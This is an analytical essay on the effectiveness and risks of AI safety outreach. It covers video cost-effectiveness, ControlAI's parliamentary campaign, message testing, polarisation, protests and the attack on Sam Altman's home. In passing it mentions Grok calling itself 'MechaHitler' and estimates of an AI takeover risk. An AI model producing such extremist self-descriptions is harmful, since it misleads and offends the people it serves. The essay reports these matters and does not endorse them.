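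Another commenter, who makes interactive training videos, complained that YouTube measures exposure but not learning. Surveys can measure learning. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory said that on average 22% of the people his group surveyed had changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk after seeing one of its media pieces, and that the change persisted. He then used circulation figures to estimate that the group had persuaded 1.8 million people. This second number is much less reliable, because people in a survey look at the article, while many newspaper readers skip it.

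The best-documented videos come from 80,000 Hours. The first dramatises *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development goes catastrophically wrong, and the second is about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*, gave these figures:

| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
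| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | about 1.4 million | about 419,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The team had expected the first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views, so both videos were successful by that standard. But the second cost slightly more and got less than a third as many views as the first, so a donor can't count on another $170,000 bringing nine million views.

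Messinger guessed that an hour of watching is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour reading the 80,000 Hours website. By that guess, the first video cost between 33 cents and $33 for the equivalent of each website hour. Messinger thought even the worst case compared well with the organisation's other programmes. However, 80,000 Hours has no good data on who watches or whether they behave differently afterwards. When a commenter asked what the videos were meant to achieve, Messinger replied that the team hadn't settled on a final measure and didn't know how much impact it was having.

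### From belief to policy

Even skilled in-person persuasion has small effects. Segerie cites a study by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd. Segerie infers that a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing, and that advocates have to keep coming back. The study supports the first inference better than the second, since a small effect from one conversation doesn't show that the effects of repeated conversations add up.

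ControlAI's meetings with British politicians seem to have gone far better. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* gives an early count of 20 signatures from 60 meetings. By May 5, 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 members of Britain's parliaments and assemblies had signed, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. About 48.5% of the briefed politicians who weren't already supporters signed, and only about three full-time staff did the work. lgonza and the post's co-author disclose that they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded.

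These results are compatible with the doorstep study, because politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open than whoever answers the door. A politician may also sign a statement without changing their attitude, because signing is easy and the list of Nobel laureates is impressive. Still, the statement mentions extinction and asks for binding regulation, so signing it is a bigger commitment than agreeing politely.

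According to the same post, ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails to politicians, which led directly to an estimated five to ten signatures. At 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signature, the Siliconversations video would have led to one or two. Emails could help in other ways, such as making a politician readier to accept a meeting, but three people meeting with politicians got far more signatures than thousands of people sending emails.

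lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which wants a climate and nature law, took five and a half years to sign up 246 parliamentarians. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask got 412 MPs to sign a motion in three and a half years, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act. ControlAI recruited quickly for such an unfamiliar issue, but it hasn't won a law. It has two House of Lords debates and a proposed amendment that would let the government shut down data centres in an AI emergency. ControlAI says it advised on the amendment, which more than ten MPs support. The Commons hadn't considered it when the comparison appeared.

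The Big Ask relied on about 200,000 people writing to their MPs, so mass pressure can work. Political scientists disagree about how often it does. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded in 2014 that economic elites dominate American policy. Paul Burstein's review of the research found that public opinion does affect policy, and that its effect grows as people care more about an issue. If Burstein is right, a video that convinces viewers that AI is dangerous won't do much unless they also come to see AI as a higher priority, and almost nobody in America named it as the top problem in 2025. If Gilens and Page are right, donors should worry more about who gets to meet policymakers. In Britain that is mostly industry. lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies over the same period, compared with about one for ControlAI.

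### Is it still neglected?

Communication was less neglected in 2026 than when these arguments began. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their output during the fellowship to be about AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 content projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

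ControlAI pays established creators, whose videos get far more views than its own. Its YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million. The sponsorship did not get ControlAI an endorsement of its main claim from the show's star, Hank Green, who said he leaned towards thinking it silly that AI would kill us.

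MIRI partly funded Plz Don't Kill Us, a bootcamp held in July 2026. According to Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us*, nearly 60 creators lived rent-free in Berkeley and had to post a short video every day, on any subject. The organisers hoped to get more views per dollar than advertising would, and to befriend people who might become famous.

Most fellows had no viral hit, and the most viewed video was a joke about a best friend and an ex-boyfriend. One fellow's TikTok about AI got more than six million views, but it debunked exaggerated claims about data centres' water use. Another fellow, who had 1.3 million followers for her hair and fashion posts, started covering AI security. Transformer, whose publisher trains journalists to cover AI, wrote about the camp before the organisers had finished a full review. Critics called the camp astroturfing, meaning a paid campaign made to look spontaneous,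 and some fellows cheerfully agreed that the definition fitted.

Spending on communication is still small. The Future of Life Institute's $1.2 million a year and the $3.2 million MIRI expected to spend on outreach in 2026 come to about 3% of what Coefficient Giving's technical team gave away in 2025, though this leaves out other spending on both communication and research. But additional videos may add less than earlier ones did. Trazzi has the impression that people who watch AI safety channels tend to subscribe to all of them, so a new channel aimed at the same viewers mostly competes with the old ones. Green's viewers and the fashion blogger's followers are better audiences to aim for.

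### Testing messages

A 2026 proposal on the EA Forum identifies a different remaining gap, the lack of an AI equivalent of Climate Outreach. This British charity sorts the public into seven groups by their values, studies what moves each group and whom it trusts, and gives away the results along with training. The proposal's author, who works in communications for nonprofits, mainly on climate change, looked through a map of more than 340 AI safety organisations and found some doing parts of this work but none doing all of it. Nobody seemed to be training doctors, clergy and other trusted people to talk about AI with sceptical adults.

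A pilot could be cheap. It would put questions about AI to the seven existing groups and draw on a 2024 survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes. The author expects modest effects and doesn't claim to know the field well. One reader doubted that public engagement was what AI safety lacked, and another asked which audience lacked it.

The case for testing messages is still fairly strong, because everyone can use the results and no single video maker has much reason to pay for them. The Future of Humanity Institute dropped a similar project for lack of staff. Since then, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans, has tested several messages and found that warnings about extinction did worst in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children did best. Segerie calls its report nearly the only systematic work he knows of, and says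 his own organisation had to experiment from scratch. He most wants to know how to move a minister's adviser from worrying about cyberattacks to worrying about loss of control. He can't learn this from a survey of the public, and there are too few such advisers to survey.

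## Backfire and the case for caution

Outreach backfires when it leaves the situation worse than silence would have. Some people oppose nearly all outreach because they think even an accurate, well-made film could draw money into AI or make safety a partisan issue. Others object only to bad outreach, such as a spokesman who exaggerates or a campaign that doesn't ask for anything. If the first group is right, the field should spend its money elsewhere, but if only bad outreach does harm, it should train people better and test what they make.

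### Mistakes that are hard to undo

In 2022 a LessWrong user wanted to tell a favourite streamer about AI safety, couldn't find a public spokesperson to recommend, and asked why people in the field hadn't made this a priority. The main reply was that nobody had shown how public awareness would help. The person replying also argued that awareness can't be undone and that public pressure is imprecise, since even "slow AGI development down" doesn't specify what to slow, where or how. They wanted anyone proposing a plan to explain how it would help, how it might fail, and why it wouldn't rule out better plans later.

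The questioner thought that awareness would at least bring in money and talent, and the reply was an example about grants. Suppose only 20 people can judge which alignment projects are promising, and together they have time to read 200 applications. Before a burst of publicity they get 200 applications, 20 of them good, and can read them all. Afterwards they get 2,000, 40 of them good, and if they read 200 at random they find about four good ones. Quick screening would help, and funders can train more evaluators, but training is slow. The example supports growing gradually more than it supports staying quiet.

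Someone from the Existential Risk Observatory replied in the same thread that beginners had little to fear. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Nick Bostrom had all sought publicity for AI risk, and at least a dozen books covered it, yet a typical news outlet still ran perhaps a few articles a year on the subject, compared with dozens or hundreds on climate. The commenter argued that since all that had changed so little, one person's first article was unlikely to do harm. It was also unlikely to achieve much, and real progress would take a lot of time and money.

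This is reassuring about the average article, but a few works reach far more people than their makers expect, as *AI 2027* did on YouTube. Sometimes a single reader also matters more than a large audience. According to Transformer, Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI.

Also in 2022, Thomas Larsen and two co-authors proposed that about half of alignment researchers should switch to "buying time", which included persuading AI companies to slow down. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, said this made him picture people "randomly spreading the gospel of AI X-risk". He compared outreach to selling hospital software, where a sensible start-up finds out who makes the purchasing decision at each hospital and calls that person instead of buying banner ads. Larsen thought ordinary employees mattered too, because one of them might notice during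 a training run that a model was rapidly becoming superhuman, stop the run and warn the company's leaders. Wentworth agreed that OpenAI, which Larsen believed had about a hundred staff, was small enough that it was possible to talk to everyone there.

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie says the verdict in 2022 was that outreach backfires when people do it poorly, and that they will do it poorly. He thinks this was probably reasonable at the time. Wentworth's main complaint about approaching random employees was milder. He thought it achieved little for the effort and wasn't sure whether it did harm. His advice to find the decision-makers is close to what Segerie now recommends.

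Laws can be hard to undo as well. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, worries that acting early will lock governments into the wrong approach. Segerie answers that if the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, the danger of doing nothing is far greater. But a higher risk also means a bad law does more harm if it blocks a better one. Segerie needs to show that an imperfect law is easier to improve than to replace, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the size of the risk.

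### Turning safety into a party issue

Another commenter in the 2022 thread said that the Obama administration had cut mercury pollution, mostly out of public view, but had made little progress on carbon dioxide, which was widely debated. The commenter thought that publicity had made carbon a partisan issue and stopped people on both sides from thinking clearly.

The questioner thought this got the cause backwards, because cutting carbon hurts so many businesses and households that a public fight was unavoidable. The commenter pointed out that coal plants had to pay for mercury filters too, and that governments had negotiated the Kyoto Protocol under little public pressure. But filters cost much less than replacing fossil fuels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of publicity.

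AI policies vary in the same way. Quiet lobbying might be enough to make companies report safety incidents, a change more like fitting a filter. Halting frontier AI development is more like giving up coal, and would cause a fight even if proposed discreetly.

By Segerie's own figures, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats in Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026. A campaign that identified the issue with one party could ruin that balance. Advocates therefore still seem to have something to lose, although Segerie says that they have little left to spoil because AI policy is already partisan.

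PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, tries to keep its message bipartisan for this reason. A reader of Transformer warned against making AI safety another left-wing cause, because a purely left-wing movement won't influence a right-wing administration. The reader's model was the successful pushback against Senator Mike Lee's plan to sell public land, which many Trump supporters opposed. Campaigners can follow this advice and still seek publicity.

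### Recruiting competitors

A commenter in the 2022 thread used John Carmack, the programmer best known for the video game *Doom*, as a cautionary example. Recruiting him to work on AI safety would have seemed like a good idea, the commenter said, but he might have ended up starting an AGI company. Carmack was in fact starting to build AGI, and expected to have time for safety once it was clearer what AGI looked like. But safety campaigners hadn't recruited him. Another commenter found an interview in which Carmack said he had become interested after Sam Altman tried to hire him at OpenAI.

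Wentworth's better example was Elon Musk, one of the first famous people to take AI risk seriously. As Wentworth tells it, Musk decided that the problem was too little access to AGI, and funded OpenAI to fix it. Wentworth noted that people disagreed about OpenAI's effect, but said it was not uncommon to think that founding it had plausibly done more harm than all the field's other outreach had done good.

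Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, calls it "pessimization" when people devoted to a goal help bring about its opposite, and he thinks activists are especially prone to it. A LessWrong post, *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, replies that Ngo compares real movements with imaginary ones that never make mistakes, when he should compare them with whoever would have been there instead. It argues that without the AI safety community, the people thinking about advanced AI would mostly have been optimistic futurists, who might not have noticed the danger until it was too late.

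Ngo accepted that people could use his concept to demoralise anyone attempting something difficult, and that it would count against the concept if he couldn't work out the mechanisms more precisely. In a 2026 follow-up, *What just happened?*, he wrote that he wasn't confident that speeding up AI had been bad for the world. He claimed more firmly that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power. This is a serious criticism of some people in AI safety, but it isn't an estimate of the effect another explainer would have.

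Landau-Taylor (2025) goes further in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, arguing that these activists have only accelerated AI and are on track to do so again. In the LessWrong discussion of the piece, one reader objected that there is no single "doomer" movement. The objection matters because many people now campaigning against AI companies had nothing to do with founding them. It is also very hard to know how fast AI would have developed if nobody had warned about it.

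Segerie replies to Ngo that the main danger is awareness without concrete requests. Advocates now have plenty of requests, such as enforcing the European Union's code of practice for AI companies. This is a good answer for officials, who often want to know what to do, but it's less reassuring about people like Musk, because a billionaire can act on the warning and ignore the request.

A better reply is that warnings reveal less than they did in 2014, when few investors had thought about AGI. Investors now know that AI is valuable without watching a safety video. Governments may be an exception, since Wentworth also worried that attention would push the United States to race China to build AGI.

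### Honest argument and access to officials

One commenter complained that advocacy very often comes with bad reasoning, and asked what involving ordinary people would add. The commenter argued that researchers, investors and governments already knew about the risk, so publicity would only simplify the discussion and create momentum that nobody could control. The commenter thought environmental policy might have gone better if the subject had been boring, because civil servants could then have considered sensible measures without pressure from anti-nuclear-power campaigners.

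Governments seem to know less than this commenter assumed. Segerie estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums didn't know that serious people see a big problem. The complaint about reasoning is harder to answer. Ngo, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, grants that climate activists did a good job of getting money into renewable energy. But he thinks alignment research is much harder to speed up, because progress is harder to measure, money is less of a bottleneck and the target moves faster. He therefore doubts that AI safety should trade some of its focus on understanding the situation for more successful activism.

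Ngo's objection is strongest if researchers become campaigners. A video maker who never worked on alignment has no research habits to lose. Still, she might share funders and conferences with researchers, who could feel awkward about publishing a result that undercuts her videos.

An organisation that campaigns can also lose its invitations to technical and diplomatic meetings. Segerie says this worry is real and that he feels it personally. CeSIA gets into such meetings partly because people see it as a serious organisation, and pure advocacy groups face unspoken limits on their access to international institutions. He proposes that some groups campaign while others do the technical and diplomatic work, as happens in older policy fields. Elmore made a similar argument in 2023. Segerie also thinks that recent public statements and events have made it less risky to speak frankly.

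This only works if officials can tell the groups apart. Anton Leicht, another writer on AI policy, doubts they will. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he thinks a popular strategy "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters".

### Do small protests look fringe?

Ruthenis wanted advocates to address the general public but thought small protests were a bad way to do it. In 2025 he argued on LessWrong that they would introduce people to AI risk as the concern of "those crazy fringe protestors", which would sabotage later attempts at persuasion. Elmore, who by then ran PauseAI US, replied that he had no evidence for this and that small protests were the only way to get big ones.

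Other users checked her second claim against past protests. One listed large protests that hadn't grown out of a series of small ones, including Hong Kong in 2019 and the George Floyd protests in 2020. Another had taken part in campaigns against an American internet copyright bill and a new railway station in Stuttgart, and didn't remember months of small protests before either. Someone answered that the Stuttgart campaign drew on decades of environmental protest in southern Germany. The Fukushima accident had likewise set off mass protests in Germany, which already had a strong movement, and almost none in some other countries. So an organisation may be useful when a shock occurs even if its own protests never grow. Attendance in San Francisco had stayed at about 25 to 40, though PauseAI had expanded to other cities.

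Neither Ruthenis nor Elmore had strong data on backfire. Ruthenis inferred how bystanders would react from his picture of a normal person, and pointed out that plenty of other people on the forums shared his concern. Elmore said there was no great dataset and never would be, but that she was confident in her model of social change. She thought Ruthenis was projecting a rationalist's reactions onto everyone else.

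A PauseAI volunteer then suggested handing out flyers in a busy place and writing down what people say. In the volunteer's experience, everyone hates AI, people are most suspicious at first when they think the person with the flyers is in favour of it, and between a quarter and a half are open to the idea of existential risk. Ruthenis said this was the sort of information he had wanted. People who stop for a flyer are probably friendlier than those who walk past, but even a rough count would be better than two people's intuitions.

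Some evidence comes from more disruptive protests, such as Insulate Britain's blockades of major roads, which most of the public disliked. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, credits Insulate Britain with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that radicals can help a whole movement in this way, but that violence can bring one down.

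### Blunt or hedged?

In 2026 one EA Forum commenter accused the AI safety community of wasting the attention that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had won. In the commenter's view, the title was a message that someone with only a few minutes could absorb, but instead of repeating it, people in the field said it wasn't that simple and described scenarios in which things turn out fine. The commenter had received nine AI safety emails that week, averaging 2,699 words. The commenter proposed frightening people first and adding the caveats once politicians could openly discuss shutting down AI labs, and accepted that this would involve exaggeration.

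The complaint about length is fair, but a message can be short without exaggerating. Many of the people who hedged think extinction is possible but far from certain, so agreeing with Yudkowsky and Soares without caveats would have meant saying something they didn't believe. The plan might also fail to persuade people, because those who learn in the second stage that someone deliberately frightened them in the first may stop listening. And the commenter gave no evidence that the caveats reduced the book's readership.

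MIRI's own policy of bluntness is easier to defend, since it asks people to say in public what they already say in private.

### Is extinction the wrong opening?

Other critics think the problem is the subject of the messaging. A tech founder writing on both forums cited the Seismic Foundation's survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. Respondents put extinction last, and concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, even as campaigners talked about it more. These figures don't show that the campaigning caused the fall. Seismic also found that 70% wanted humans to stay in control of decisions, so people may care about control but not recognise it in the terms the field usually uses.

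The founder also cited a randomised trial by Social Change Lab, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The trial is better evidence about mobilising people than a poll about their worries, because over a quarter of participants signed a real petition by the end.

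The founder saw the same pattern in public campaigns. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in small-town Pennsylvania got over 1,800 signatures. This is a poor comparison, because signing a petition is much easier than going to a protest. The founder also acknowledged that ControlAI had used warnings about extinction to win over more than a hundred British parliamentarians. The message that works best for opening a private meeting with a politician may work badly with a crowd.

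Seismic's remedy is "issue bundling", starting with something people already care about, such as jobs or mental health, and moving on to catastrophic risk later. For example, one of Segerie's readers suggested that a campaigner who is asked about racist AI systems could agree that they are a problem, then add that the companies couldn't reliably fix them even if they wanted to, because they don't know how to control what they build. This introduces the alignment problem without dismissing anyone's concern.

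Leicht told Transformer that a movement addressing everyone's concerns would end up dropping existential risk. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied that Congress will deal with AI anyway, and that whoever organises will shape the law. Leicht's worry seems reasonable for demands that don't overlap with efforts to reduce existential risk. For example, a ban on new data centres in one county wouldn't stop a dangerous model from being trained in another. But independent testing or incident reporting could help with both child safety and loss of control.

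Some critics fear the opposite, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and the rest British. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

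The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. People still rated present harms as more likely. The results on distraction were mixed:

- In the second experiment, the catastrophic headlines lowered ratings of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points out of ten. After correction for the number of tests, this narrowly missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.051).
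- The third experiment, which had more participants, found no significant change (+0.11).
- Ratings of how likely present harms were rose by 0.36 points in the second experiment and 0.07 in the third, but neither rise was significant after correction.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, is less cautious and says that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make readers stop caring about bias or job losses, but they don't show whether years of such headlines would change what editors cover or what legislators have time for. The experiments also date from the first half of 2024, when people had less experience of AI.

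### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reported that he had written online about existential risk from AI and had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over a couple of years. Officers reportedly found a document in his backpack listing other AI executives' names and home addresses.

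PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". It had already forbidden its members from doing anything illegal.

The article in Transformer argued that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of how AI safety developed, with a small technical community warning of extinction before it had built a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. The article also gave a reason to doubt that the warnings themselves were to blame. Climate activists have told the public for decades that the stakes are existential, and there has been less violence than one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people.

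One attack can't settle this. The suspect's posts show that he had come across the field's arguments, but not that they caused the attack, and millions of other people have heard the same arguments without attacking anyone. The claim about coalitions is also uncertain because, if the allegations are true, he carried out the attack even though he had already found an organised, nonviolent group.

Organisations can more easily control what their spokespeople say about violence, and they can warn people about extinction without using violent language. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk, parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after little more than two weeks. Clips had surfaced of him saying on a podcast that the proper reaction to the AI race was to "burn down" the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and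 had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down.
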